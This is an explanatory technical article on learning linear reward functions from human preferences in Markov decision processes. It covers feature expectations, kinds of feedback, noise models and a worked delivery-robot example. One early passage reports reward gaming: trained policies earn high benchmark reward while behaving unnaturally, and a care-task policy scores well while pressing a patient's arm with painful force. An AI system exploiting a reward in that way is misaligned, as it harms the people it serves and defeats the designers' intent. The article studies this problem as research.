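# Learning Linear Reward Functions from Human Preferences in Markov Decision Processes

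## The setting: features, weights, trajectories and starting states

Learning a reward function from human preferences is a way to find out what a person wants from a machine that makes many decisions in a row, such as a robot, a car or a route planner. The person judges examples of behaviour, usually by picking the better of two, instead of writing the goal as a formula. An algorithm then fits a reward (a number for each step, higher for better) to those judgements. In the linear version, a designer lists k measurable features of a step, such as the time it takes or how close it comes to a pedestrian, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, so the algorithm only has to learn the k weights.

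Robotics groups still work this way. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) simulate a robot arm that carries a utensil past a stove, a person and an overhead rack. Four features matter to the simulated user, including the horizontal distance to the stove and to the person, and the robot has to learn their weights. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) suggest trip duration in seconds and trip cost in dollars as features for a car journey.

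### A decision process with the reward missing

A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model of acting step by step when the results of actions may be uncertain. It has six parts:

- a set of states, each a full description of the situation at one moment;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after a given action in a given state;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks the weight of later rewards (γ = 1 means no shrinking);
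- an initial-state distribution p0, the probabilities with which an episode begins in each state;
- a reward function r, which attaches a number to every step.

"Markov" means that the past affects the next state only through the current state and action. A policy, written π, specifies the probability of taking each action in each state. Given all six parts, standard algorithms can compute a policy with the highest expected total reward, at least when the process is not too large.

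A Markov decision process without its reward function still describes how actions change the state, but it no longer ranks one policy above another. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write such a model as MDP\R. Reward learning starts from an MDP\R and uses a person's judgements to infer the missing reward function.

### Why people infer rewards instead of writing them

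Abbeel and Ng use highway driving as an example. A driver keeps a safe following distance, stays away from the kerb and pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and tries not to change lanes too often. Writing a reward function requires specifying exactly how to trade these goals off against each other. Abbeel and Ng did not believe they could do this confidently, even though they both knew how to drive. They reported that, in practice, engineers adjusted the reward by hand until the behaviour looked right. More than twenty years later, Shi and Knox still describe trial and error as the common method, even among experts.

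Language models now write some reward functions, and in many tests they write better ones than people do. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward as Python code, trains a policy on it, looks at the result and revises the code. Most of the rewards are weighted sums, and the later rounds mostly adjust the coefficients, so the weights still have to be set, now by the language model. Two of the researchers also watched recordings of the trained policies. On a benchmark of simulated humanoid robots, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. A scripted robot that hopped while facing backwards earned a comparable score. In a simulated care task, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well even though it at one point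 pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Two raters are too few to establish how common such failures are, though the last case is clearly a failure.

Describing the task in more detail does not reliably fix this. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) asked a language model to write reward functions for pandemic lockdown rules, insulin dosing and highway driving. When they gave the model an extremely detailed description of the intended reward, the function it wrote was often no better aligned with that reward than when they gave it no description. They were arguing for their own preference-based method, which did better in the same tests.

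A learned reward can apply in situations that the person it was learned from never encountered, provided that its features still mean the same thing there. One could instead copy a competent person's actions, but Abbeel and Ng object that traffic differs on every trip, so a copied sequence of driving actions soon stops suiting the conditions.

### Features, weights and a delivery robot

The feature map φ takes a step and returns a list of k numbers. The weights w are another list of k numbers, one for each feature, and the reward of a step is their product summed over the features:

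r = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_kφ_k

Papers differ on which parts of a step φ depends on. Abbeel and Ng let it depend on the state alone and note that adding the action causes no difficulty. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, let it depend on the whole transition (the state, action and next state). The wider definition helps when an event such as arriving somewhere matters. In Glazier and colleagues' grid world, each cell is blue, green or uncoloured, and the colour part of φ has a 1 in the matching position and 0 elsewhere.

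A made-up delivery robot of the same kind gives an example small enough to work through by hand. Each step has exactly one of three features: it moves along road, moves through mud, or enters the goal. A road step has φ = (1, 0, 0), a mud step has φ = (0, 1, 0), and the final step into the goal has φ = (0, 0, 1). The person's true weights, which the robot does not know, are w = (−1, −3, 10), so the reward is −1 for a road step, −3 for a mud step and 10 for entering the goal. There is no discount, and the episode ends when the robot reaches the goal.

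The robot starts at one of two depots. It begins at s1 with probability 0.8 and at s2 with probability 0.2. Three trajectories from s1 and two from s2 are of interest:

| Start | Trajectory | Road steps | Mud steps | Goal entries | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | A | 4 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| s1 | B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| s1 | G | 5 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| s2 | E | 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| s2 | F | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

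Trajectory A goes around the mud, while B goes through it. G wanders along the road for five steps without reaching the destination. From s2, E takes a long, dry detour and F takes a short route with one muddy step. Each step shows exactly one feature, so the three counts in each row add up to the number of steps, which are five for A, four for B and nine for E. The trajectories differ in length and starting state, and both differences complicate comparisons.

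### From step rewards to the return of a trajectory

A trajectory τ is a sequence of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, that begins in a starting state s₀. Its length |τ| is the number of transitions, and trajectories may vary in length. A segment is a contiguous part of a trajectory. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) counts length the same way, so a segment with five transitions contains five actions and six states.

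The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards. In *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories*, Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr (2016) show that the return is linear in the same weights as the step reward. Here φₜ denotes the features of step t, and every sum runs from t = 0 to |τ| − 1.

1. By definition, the return is Σ γᵗ rₜ.
2. Put w·φₜ in place of rₜ, which gives Σ γᵗ (w·φₜ).
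3. The weights are the same at every step, so they come out of the sum: w · (Σ γᵗ φₜ).

The bracket in the last line is the feature sum of the trajectory, Φ(τ) = Σ γᵗ φₜ, and so

return of τ = w·Φ(τ).

Without discounting, Φ(τ) is a count of each feature, as in the table. For trajectory A it is (4, 0, 1), so the return is −1·4 − 3·0 + 10·1 = 6.

With a discount, the order of events also matters. Suppose γ were 0.9 and B consisted of road, mud, mud, goal, in that order. Its feature sum would be (1, 0.9 + 0.81, 0.729) = (1, 1.71, 0.729) and its return 1.16. If the two muddy steps came first, the feature sum would be (0.81, 1.9, 0.729) and the return would fall to 0.78, because the mud would be discounted less.

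A person can judge a whole delivery without rating each step. Burchfiel and colleagues note that, since the same vector w appears in both the step reward and the return, an algorithm that estimates w from judgements of whole trajectories also estimates the reward of every step. They tested this on a satellite image divided into 1,350 squares, with five features for grass, tree, road, dirt and shrub. A simulated judge gave noisy scores to whole paths across the image, and linear regression on the feature sums produced a reward for each square.

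If a trajectory never ends and γ = 1, its feature sum can grow without limit. Abbeel and Ng avoid this by requiring γ < 1. If features lie between 0 and 1, no entry of the sum can then exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. Knox and colleagues mostly keep γ = 1 and use tasks with terminal states, after which every reward is zero. The delivery robot task also uses γ = 1 and terminal states.

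### From trajectories to the value of a policy

A policy does not fix a single trajectory. The episode may begin in different states, the policy may choose at random, and the same action may lead to different places. The value of a policy is its expected return, averaged over all of this. The average passes through the weights just as the sum did:

1. The value of π is the expected value of Σ γᵗ rₜ, with the first state drawn from p0 and the actions chosen by π.
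2. Putting w·φₜ in place of rₜ gives the expected value of w·(Σ γᵗ φₜ).
3. The weights are constants, so they come out of the expectation: w · E[Σ γᵗ φₜ].

The expected feature sum is the policy's feature expectation, μ(π). Abbeel and Ng introduced the term along with the identity

value of π = w·μ(π).

Keeping the starting states separate is sometimes convenient. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) defines a vector μ(s) for each starting state s, so that w·μ(s) is the policy's value from that state. Averaging these vectors, weighted by their probabilities in p0, gives μ(π).

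For the delivery robot, movement is certain and a policy amounts to one route from each depot. If it takes A from s1 and F from s2, then

μ = 0.8 × (4, 0, 1) + 0.2 × (2, 1, 1) = (3.6, 0.2, 1),

and its value is −3.6 − 0.6 + 10 = 5.8. Averaging the two returns directly gives the same number, 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 5. Among the policies that always arrive, this one is the best:

| From s1 | From s2 | μ | Value |
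|---|---|---|---|
| A | F | (3.6, 0.2, 1) | 5.8 |
| A | E | (4.8, 0, 1) | 5.2 |
| B | F | (1.2, 1.8, 1) | 3.4 |
| B | E | (2.4, 1.6, 1) | 2.8 |

The μ column depends on the map, the depots and the routes, while the person's preferences are represented only in w. If the penalty for mud were 1 instead of 3, the μ column would be the same, but B with F would be the best policy, with a value of 7.

The reward therefore depends on behaviour only through k numbers. Two policies with the same μ have the same value for every w, even if they behave differently. If a second dry route from s1 also had four road steps and one goal entry but ran past a school, no choice of the three weights could favour one dry route over the other.

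Choosing at random between policies averages their feature expectations. If the robot tosses a fair coin at the start of each episode to choose between the first and third policies in the table, its μ is the midpoint of theirs, (2.4, 1, 1), and its value is the midpoint of their values, 4.6. Abbeel and Ng use this to build a policy for any weighted average of the feature expectations of policies they already have.

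### Where the formulation came from

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied how to recover a reward in a Markov decision process in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and looked for rewards that would make it so. For very large state spaces, they approximated the reward by a linear function of features. They found that many rewards fit any given behaviour, so they preferred one that separates the observed policy from other policies as widely as possible.

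Abbeel and Ng's contribution four years later was to see that a learner need not settle on the right reward in order to perform well. Write μ_E for the expert's feature expectation, which the learner estimates by averaging the feature sums of demonstrated trajectories. If a policy π comes within a distance ε of μ_E, then for any weights of length at most 1,

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

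The policy is almost as good as the expert under the true weights, whatever they are. To find such a policy, the algorithm starts a collection with an arbitrary policy. In each round it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy in the collection by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It stops when the widest margin is at most ε. A person can then inspect the policies and choose one, or the program can mix them to get close to μ_E.

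Abbeel and Ng prove that 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ) demonstrated trajectories are enough to reach accuracy ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where γ is the discount. This bound does not depend on the number of states. Their first experiment used a 128 by 128 grid (16,384 states), with one feature for each of 64 square regions. The learner came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, while methods that copied the expert's actions needed far more or never came close.

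In the second experiment, one of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. The algorithm reproduced all five, including a "nasty" style that aimed at other cars. The weight on collisions was +0.234 for that style and −0.077 for the "nice" one. Those signs are sensible, but the theory guarantees only the performance of the policy, not the weights themselves. That was enough for imitation, but it is weaker than one would like when the aim is to learn what the person wants and use it elsewhere.

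Learning from preferences uses the same Φ, μ and w, but the evidence is a person's judgments of the driving they see instead of their own driving. The person doesn't have to drive well, or at all.

### What the linear assumption rules out

The reward has to be linear in the features, but the features can be any function of the state. In one of Merker and colleagues' tasks, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee, and one feature is how upright the cup is. Uprightness is a nonlinear, trigonometric function of the arm's joint angles, but the reward is still linear in uprightness. The features may come from a designer, a learning algorithm or a language model given a description of the task.

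Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that assuming the reward is linear in the features φ does not limit what it can express, since φ can be non-linear. In the extreme case, given by Abbeel and Ng, there is a separate feature for every state-action pair, and a weighted sum can represent any reward over those pairs.

This is correct when one is free to choose φ, but it is less reassuring once the features are fixed. With the delivery robot's three features, a muddy step carries the same penalty as three road steps whether the robot is carrying soup or newspapers. If the person minds mud only when the robot is carrying soup, the designer has to add a feature for "mud while carrying soup". If the person minds only the first muddy step, because the wheels are already dirty after that, the state must record whether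 the wheels are dirty. Noise outside a school has no effect on the learned reward unless noise is one of the features.

The fully general feature map also has drawbacks. In Abbeel and Ng's grid, one feature per cell would mean 16,384 weights instead of 64, and their bound on the number of demonstrations grows slightly faster than k, the number of features. Learning would also no longer carry over between places, because if each muddy cell has its own weight, a judgement about mud on one street is no evidence about mud on the next.

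Shi and Knox credit Ng and Russell with the argument that linear rewards are needed for computational feasibility and are generally sufficient, with any non-linearity placed in the features. They add that people can interpret the weights, and that their method of choosing questions relies on geometry that works only for linear rewards. These are good practical reasons to assume a linear reward, but they are not evidence that a person's wishes are linear in the features.

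A small departure from linearity causes a limited loss in performance. Abbeel and Ng suppose that the true reward is w·φ plus an error term in each state, and show that their learner then falls short of the expert by an amount at most proportional to the largest error. But the constant of proportionality can be large. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 at every step can add up to 1 over a long episode.

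A designer rarely knows in advance whether the leftover is small in a given task. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, if the true reward is linear in the chosen features, a relatively small number of well-chosen comparisons is enough in principle to generalise to all trajectories. The paper also notes that in practice one generally knows neither whether the reward is linear nor which comparisons to choose, and that significantly more data is expected to be needed than the theorem requires.

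## Kinds of feedback and what each says about the weights

The simplest judgement a person can give about the delivery robot is which of two deliveries was better. Suppose someone watches A, the dry route from s1, and B, the route through the mud, and prefers A. If the person makes no mistakes, the return of A is at least the return of B. Both returns are linear in w, so the answer becomes an inequality on the weights:

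w·(Φ(A) − Φ(B)) ≥ 0.

The feature sums are (4, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 1), so the feature difference is (3, −2, 0) and the inequality is 3w_road − 2w_mud ≥ 0. If w_road is −1, w_mud must be −1.5 or lower. The true weights satisfy the inequality, since −3 + 6 = 3. Both routes reach the goal, so the goal weight cancels, and a preference between A and B gives no evidence about that weight either way.

### Feedback as a choice from a set

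Many other things people do around robots fit the same pattern. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe a piece of feedback by the set of options the person chose from and by a "grounding", a rule that assigns a trajectory to each option. In a comparison, the options are the two trajectories shown, and the grounding assigns each one to itself. A person who switches a robot off also makes a choice, though an implicit one, because they could have let it continue.

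Jeon and colleagues assume that the probability of picking an option is proportional to exp(β × return), where the return is that of the option's trajectory and β measures the person's consistency. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the options with the highest return. In the error-free limit, a choice c* from a set C therefore gives

w·(Φ(c*) − Φ(c)) ≥ 0 for every other option c in C,

where Φ(c) is the feature sum of the trajectory that c stands for. Some options stand for several possible trajectories. The instruction "avoid the rug", for example, stands for every path that stays off the rug, and the inequality then compares average feature sums.

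The weak point is the set C, because the algorithm has to guess the options when they are only implied. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the reward estimate worse.

### Demonstrations, corrections and emergency stops

In a demonstration, the person chooses from all the trajectories they could have performed. If someone drives the robot along A, and we assume they made no error, then A is at least as good as every other trajectory from s1. This includes B and also G, the trajectory that never arrives. The difference Φ(A) − Φ(G) is (−1, 0, 1), so w_goal ≥ w_road, which involves the goal weight, unlike the inequality against B. One demonstration can produce very many inequalities, but they all depend on the person's skill. Someone who drives through the mud because they don't know the dry route produces the false inequality 2w_mud − 3w_road ≥ 0, though they might well have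 picked A if shown both routes.

In a correction, the person changes what the robot is already doing, for example by pushing its arm at one moment. Jeon and colleagues interpret the push as a new trajectory that passes through the new position, keeps the original endpoints and otherwise stays close to the original path. They treat the push as a choice among all the pushes the person could have given. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* uses a simpler interpretation that compares the corrected trajectory only with the original one. If the delivery robot sets out on B and the person steers it onto A, this comparison again gives 3w_road − 2w_mud ≥ 0.

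*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) traces learning from corrections back to Bajcsy and colleagues, who treated a person's pushes as evidence about a hidden reward and updated the weights while the robot moved. Later researchers accounted for uncertainty about the weights and made the updates more robust to clumsy pushes. In the 2026 paper, the person can also move things in the scene instead of changing the robot's path.

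Switching the robot off counts as choosing the trajectory up to that moment, followed by standing still, over the full trajectory. Suppose standing still scores zero on all three features, and the person stops G after two of its five road steps. The halted trajectory has the feature sum (2, 0, 0) and the full one has (5, 0, 0). The steps before the stop cancel, so only the three prevented steps remain in the inequality −3w_road ≥ 0, which means the weight on road steps is zero or negative.

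Stops can also lead an algorithm to false conclusions about the weights if it assumes the wrong choice set. Suppose the robot has taken the first road step of B, and the person stops it because they would have preferred A. An algorithm that assumes the only options were "stop" and "carry on" leaves out A. It compares (1, 0, 0) with (1, 2, 1) and concludes that −2w_mud − w_goal ≥ 0, meaning that reaching the goal is not worth two muddy steps. Under the true weights it is worth it, because the goal adds 10 and the two muddy steps subtract only 6.

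### The best of K, and full rankings

A robot can show a person K trajectories at once and ask for the best. The answer gives K − 1 inequalities on the weights, one for each trajectory not chosen. If the person picks A from A, B and G, the algorithm learns that they prefer A to B and to G, but nothing about how B compares with G.

A full ranking also gives the order of B and G. If the person ranks A above B above G, the new inequality has the feature difference Φ(B) − Φ(G) = (−4, 2, 1). The inequality between A and G is then redundant, because it is the sum of the other two: (3, −2, 0) + (−4, 2, 1) = (−1, 0, 1). A ranking of K trajectories contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, but if the person makes no errors, the inequalities from the K − 1 neighbouring pairs imply all the others.

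For people who do make errors, the usual model is Plackett-Luce. It treats a ranking as a series of best-of-the-rest choices: the person picks the best of all K, then the best of the remaining K − 1, and so on, and the model multiplies the probabilities. With β = 0.2 and returns of 6, 3 and −5, the calculation for A, B, G is as follows:

1. The person picks A from all three with probability e^1.2 / (e^1.2 + e^0.6 + e^−1) = 0.60.
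2. They pick B from the remaining two with probability e^0.6 / (e^0.6 + e^−1) = 0.83.
3. The ranking A, B, G therefore has probability 0.60 × 0.83 = 0.50.

One can instead break the ranking into all its pairs and treat each pair as a separate comparison. This is simpler but ignores that the pairs came from one answer.

It is unclear how much larger groups or fuller rankings reduce the number of questions needed to learn the weights. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Saha and Gopalan, 2018) studies the search for a nearly best item among n items. If people name only the winner of each group, the number of questions needed grows at the same rate for large groups as for pairs. If they rank the top m, the theoretical minimum falls by a factor of m. Each item in that study has its own score, whereas the scores of trajectories all depend on the same few weights, so the reduction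 may differ for them.

The gain from longer rankings can disappear in practice. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) had a vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rank camera images of a simulated robot arm by how far the task had progressed. They asked four questions per round of training, each about either a single pair or a group of three, four or five images. A ranking of five implies ten pairs, so the longer questions supplied up to ten times as many comparisons. The best ranking size reached a success rate of 86% on opening a drawer, compared with 89% for single pairs, 54% on closing a door, compared with 39%, and 41% on pressing a button, compared with 38%.

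These differences are mostly noise, since each method had only five training runs and the standard errors were as large as about 20 percentage points. Choosing the best of three ranking sizes after the fact also biases the comparison in favor of rankings. Breaking the rankings into pairs did about as well as Plackett-Luce. Katkuri and colleagues cite work by Lee, Yi and Oh, who proved that longer rankings can make learning more efficient when the options are informative. In practice, however, Lee, Yi and Oh got better results by breaking the rankings into pairs. All of this is weak evidence about people ranking whole trajectories.

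### Ties and degrees of preference

Sometimes neither trajectory is clearly better. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, let people answer "About Equal" and add a number to the model for the smallest difference a person can perceive. Call it h. In the error-free limit, a tie between A and B then means

−h ≤ w·(Φ(A) − Φ(B)) ≤ h.

A tie can be more informative than a preference, as long as the person has considered the choice and is not answering out of boredom. It narrows the weights to a band around the boundary, whereas a preference leaves half of the weight space. If the person had called A and B about equal, the algorithm would have learned that the penalty for a muddy step is about 1.5 times the penalty for a road step. A preference gives only a minimum or a maximum for that ratio.

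With noisy answers, the person prefers A with probability 1/(1 + exp(h − d)), where d is A's return minus B's. The formula for B is the same with −d, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. In simulations with h = 1, Bıyık and colleagues found that allowing ties consistently reduced the number of wrong answers, and learning was faster.

Many datasets do not let people report a tie. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) showed in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* that when people who see no difference have to choose anyway and pick at random, an algorithm that treats their answers as real preferences underestimates the differences in return. With h = 1, it would estimate the true difference of 3 between A and B as 2.6, and a true difference of 1 as 0.8. Shrinking every difference by the same proportion would not change the ranking of policies, but these shrink by 13% and 20%, so the learned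 weights are somewhat distorted as well as smaller. Liu and colleagues had no human data with ties, so they had language models label the ties in an existing dataset. On that dataset, fine-tuning worked better with a preference model that allows for ties than with one that does not.

Discarding ties causes a different problem, because it makes the options look easier to tell apart than they are. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examines human votes between pairs of AI models and finds that ties are most common where the two models are closest in quality (a correlation of −0.575 between the tie rate and the margin). Dropping the ties therefore leaves a larger share of clear cases.

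People can also say how strongly they prefer something. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey, describes methods that turn "slightly better" and "significantly better" into margins. In the linear setting, a margin m replaces the zero in the inequality, giving w·(feature difference) ≥ m. A stronger preference gets a larger m, but someone has to choose the value for each phrase.

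### Numerical scores

A score is more informative because it gives an equation for the weights. If a judge gives trajectory τ a score v, then v = w·Φ(τ) plus some error. Burchfiel and colleagues use ordinary linear regression to find the weights. They stack the feature sums of the scored trajectories as the rows of a matrix M and find the w for which Mw is closest to the list of scores.

A unique answer requires at least k trajectories with linearly independent feature sums, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. A, B and G qualify, and a judge who scores them 6, 3 and −5 gives away all three weights:

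1. G has five road steps and nothing else, so 5w_road = −5 and w_road = −1.
2. A gives 4w_road + w_goal = 6, so w_goal = 10.
3. B gives w_road + 2w_mud + w_goal = 3, so w_mud = −3.

Any number of error-free comparisons among the same three trajectories would leave a range of possible weights. Scores, however, have to approximate the sum of the person's rewards, including its zero point. Suppose the judge dislikes negative marks and adds 5 to every score, making them 11, 8 and 0. The same calculation then gives w = (0, −1.5, 11). Road steps now have zero reward, so from s2 the robot takes the long detour E instead of F, which lowers the value of its policy from 5.8 to 5.2. The offset doesn't affect comparisons, because a constant added to both scores cancels. The regression could estimate the offset as another unknown, but it would need at least one more scored trajectory.

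Burchfiel and colleagues bound the damage that scoring errors can do. Let δ be the largest error in any score and ε the largest gap between a score and the regression's prediction of it. Their condition concerns the convex hull of the scored feature sums, which is the set of all their weighted averages. If the feature expectations of both the truly best policy and the policy that is optimal for the learned weights lie in the hull, then

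value loss ≤ 2(δ + ε).

The proof is short:

1. A policy in the hull has a feature expectation that is a weighted average of scored feature sums, so its true value is the same average of the true returns, and its learned value is the same average of the predicted ones.
2. Each predicted return is within ε of the given score, which is within δ of the true return. The learned value of the policy is therefore within δ + ε of its true value.
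3. Under the learned weights, the learned policy looks at least as good as the truly best one. At worst, the regression overrates the first by δ + ε and underrates the second by δ + ε, and the two errors add up.

This bound is useful because one can calculate every term except δ after the regression, although one cannot check the hull condition without knowing the best policy. That condition is demanding. If the best policy is in the hull, its value is a weighted average of the scored trajectories' returns, so at least one of those trajectories already has a return at least as high. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a robot that has to improve on everything the judge has seen.

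For a policy whose feature expectation lies outside the hull, a more general version of the bound writes that expectation as a linear combination of the scored ones and multiplies δ + ε by the smallest possible sum of the coefficients' absolute values. For the judge who adds 5, this sum is 1.02 for the best policy and 1.16 for the learned one. The bound on the value loss is therefore (1.02 + 1.16) × 5 = 10.9, while the actual loss is 0.6.

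The satellite-image experiment is more encouraging than the theory. The simulated judge scored 30 randomly generated trajectories. When it rounded its scores into five bins, the learned policy still achieved over 0.8 of the optimal value on average. With errors of up to 100% in each score, the policy reached almost 0.8 with nine trajectories. Burchfiel and colleagues also tried about 63,000 image features, using a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero, and reached more than 0.88 with 30 error-free scores.

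These fractions are slightly inflated because the researchers first shifted all rewards to make the lowest zero, which gives even a poor policy some reward. More importantly, the simulated judge's scores were the true sum of rewards plus noise. The experiment shows that regression copes with imprecise scores, but it did not test scores from a person who judges a route by its worst moment.

### What each form asks of the person

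| Feedback | Error-free condition on w | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two | One inequality | Recognise the better one |
| Tie | A band around zero | Notice that the difference is negligible |
| Best of K | K − 1 inequalities | Keep K trajectories in mind |
| Ranking of K | K − 1 inequalities in a chain | Also put the worse ones in order |
| Score | One equation, plus error | Keep to a numerical scale with a fixed zero |
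| Correction | One inequality or more | See an improvement and make it |
| Emergency stop | One inequality | Foresee what the robot is about to do |
| Demonstration | One inequality per alternative | Perform the task nearly optimally |

In *APReL*, a software library for preference learning, Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) list practical drawbacks of several kinds of feedback. Demonstrations are difficult to collect on a robot with many joints, physical corrections can be unsafe, and ratings take more mental effort than comparisons or rankings. Comparisons are easy but carry at most one bit of information each. Picking the best of five options gives at most 2.3 bits, and ranking all five gives at most 6.9.

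In a user study in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), participants found comparisons with an "About Equal" option slightly but consistently easier to answer than scale questions, which ask how strongly they prefer one trajectory. The two kinds of question did not differ significantly in how expressive participants found them or in the reward the robot later earned.

People can score or compare performances without being able to do the task themselves. Burchfiel and colleagues give the examples of athletics and cooking, where many people can judge a performance they could not give. When a person can do the task well, though, there is rarely a better way to start than with a demonstration. In gridworld simulations, Jeon and colleagues found demonstrations most useful early on and comparisons better for fine-tuning afterwards.

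### Using several kinds together

Most kinds of feedback become inequalities on the same w, so an algorithm can pool them. If the answers are noisy but independent given the weights, it multiplies their probabilities. Jeon and colleagues tried this on a simulated robot arm whose reward had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a person. They first specified weights that worked in two training scenes. Many other weight vectors produced the same behaviour there but the wrong trajectories in two test scenes. One improved trajectory and one comparison then ruled out enough of them that every remaining weight vector gave the right trajectory in all four scenes.

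When a person can choose between kinds of feedback, the choice itself also gives information about the weights. For example, someone who hits the off switch when they could have given a gentle push has decided that a push would not be enough.

Larger tests give more mixed results. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments, including walking robots and highway driving. Other kinds matched or beat comparisons across the environments. Descriptions, which attach a value to a group of similar states and actions, generally did best and held up best under noise, but Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions are hard to collect from real people. Averaging the rewards learned from all six kinds matched the best single kind for one simulated runner (HalfCheetah) but did no better than the average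 single kind for another (Walker2d). Their rewards were neural networks, and their simulated people made errors of a mathematically convenient form, so the ranking of the six could easily change with human answers.

In the linear setting, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* tests mixtures of feedback kinds on gridworlds with lava. When a simulated teacher knew the true weights and chose the feedback carefully, the value loss on unseen maps fell to nearly zero, both with mixtures and with each kind alone. With randomly drawn feedback, emergency stops worked better than comparisons. The stops tended to come just before the robot entered the lava, which had by far the largest penalty, whereas the two trajectories in a comparison rarely differed in how much lava they touched.

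## Modelling how a person chooses between two trajectories

Turning a person's answer into an inequality on the weights assumes that the answer is certainly correct, but people make mistakes. Someone whose wishes match the delivery robot's true weights may still pick the muddy route B over the dry route A because they miscounted the steps or looked away. Most algorithms therefore use a preference model, a formula for the probability of each answer given the weights.

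### The Bradley-Terry model

The standard model applies the rule that Jeon and colleagues use for every kind of feedback, with probabilities proportional to exp(β × return), to two trajectories with returns R₁ and R₂:

1. The probability of choosing the first is exp(βR₁) / (exp(βR₁) + exp(βR₂)).
2. Dividing top and bottom by exp(βR₁) turns this into 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R₁ − R₂))).
3. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function, and each return is w·Φ, so

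P(first over second) = σ(β w·(Φ₁ − Φ₂)).

The log-odds of the choice equal β times the difference in return, which makes this a Bradley-Terry model. A's return exceeds B's by 3, so at β = 1 the person picks A with probability σ(3) ≈ 0.95. The probability falls to 0.65 at β = 0.2 and to 0.5 at β = 0.

Economists and psychologists know the underlying assumption as the Luce-Shepard choice rule, which dates from the late 1950s. When the options are segments, each segment's score is its partial return, the sum of the rewards within it.

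### Why choices cannot separate β from the length of w

The formula contains β and w only as a product. If the weights were (−2, −6, 20) and β were 0.5, the margin between A and B would be 6, and the probability would again be σ(0.5 × 6) = 0.95. The same holds for every other pair of trajectories, so we cannot tell a person with weak preferences who answers carefully from one with strong preferences who answers carelessly, however many choices we observe.

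This doesn't affect the choice of policy, because multiplying all the weights by a positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Researchers therefore constrain either β or the length of w. Knox and colleagues set β to 1, so a longer w means more consistent answers, while Merker and colleagues limit the length of w to at most 1 and keep β as a separate parameter.

The distinction between rescaling the reward and changing β does matter when an algorithm combines the answers with something else. Knox and colleagues mention fitting procedures that add a second term to the quantity they minimise. Rescaling the reward would change that term too, whereas changing β would not. The distinction also matters when an algorithm pools answers from different people. If a careful person and a careless one want the same things, using the same β for both gives the careless person's answers too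 much weight.

### Error-free choice as a limit

As β grows, σ approaches a step function and each answer becomes an inequality again. Jeon and colleagues describe this inequality as a hyperplane that cuts the set of feasible linear rewards in half.

This limit keeps the geometry simple, but it assumes the person never makes a mistake, so a single error can permanently rule out the true weights. At β = 1, a person who answers 20 independent comparisons, each with a margin of 3, has a 62% chance of making at least one error.

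Error-free answers also don't show how large the differences in return are. Suppose β is 0.2 and many people with the same wishes compare A with B and B with G. About 65% prefer A in the first pair and 83% prefer B in the second. The log-odds are 0.6 and 1.6, so the second difference in return is 8/3 times the first, which matches the true differences of 3 and 8. If nobody erred, both percentages would be 100% and we would know only the order of the three trajectories.

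### Segment regret

Partial return ignores what happens before and after the segment. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading for the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because it leaves out the crash penalty, although most people would presumably prefer the driving in the second.

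In their 2022 paper they propose that people judge a segment by its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of optimal ones. Write V*(s) for the highest expected return obtainable from state s. When the results of actions are certain, the regret of one step is V*(sₜ) − (rₜ + V*(sₜ₊₁)). Adding up the steps cancels all the values in between, which leaves, for a segment that runs from s₀ to sₙ,

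segment regret = V*(s₀) − (partial return + V*(sₙ)).

The probability of choosing the first segment is σ(β(regret₂ − regret₁)), so people tend to choose the lower regret.

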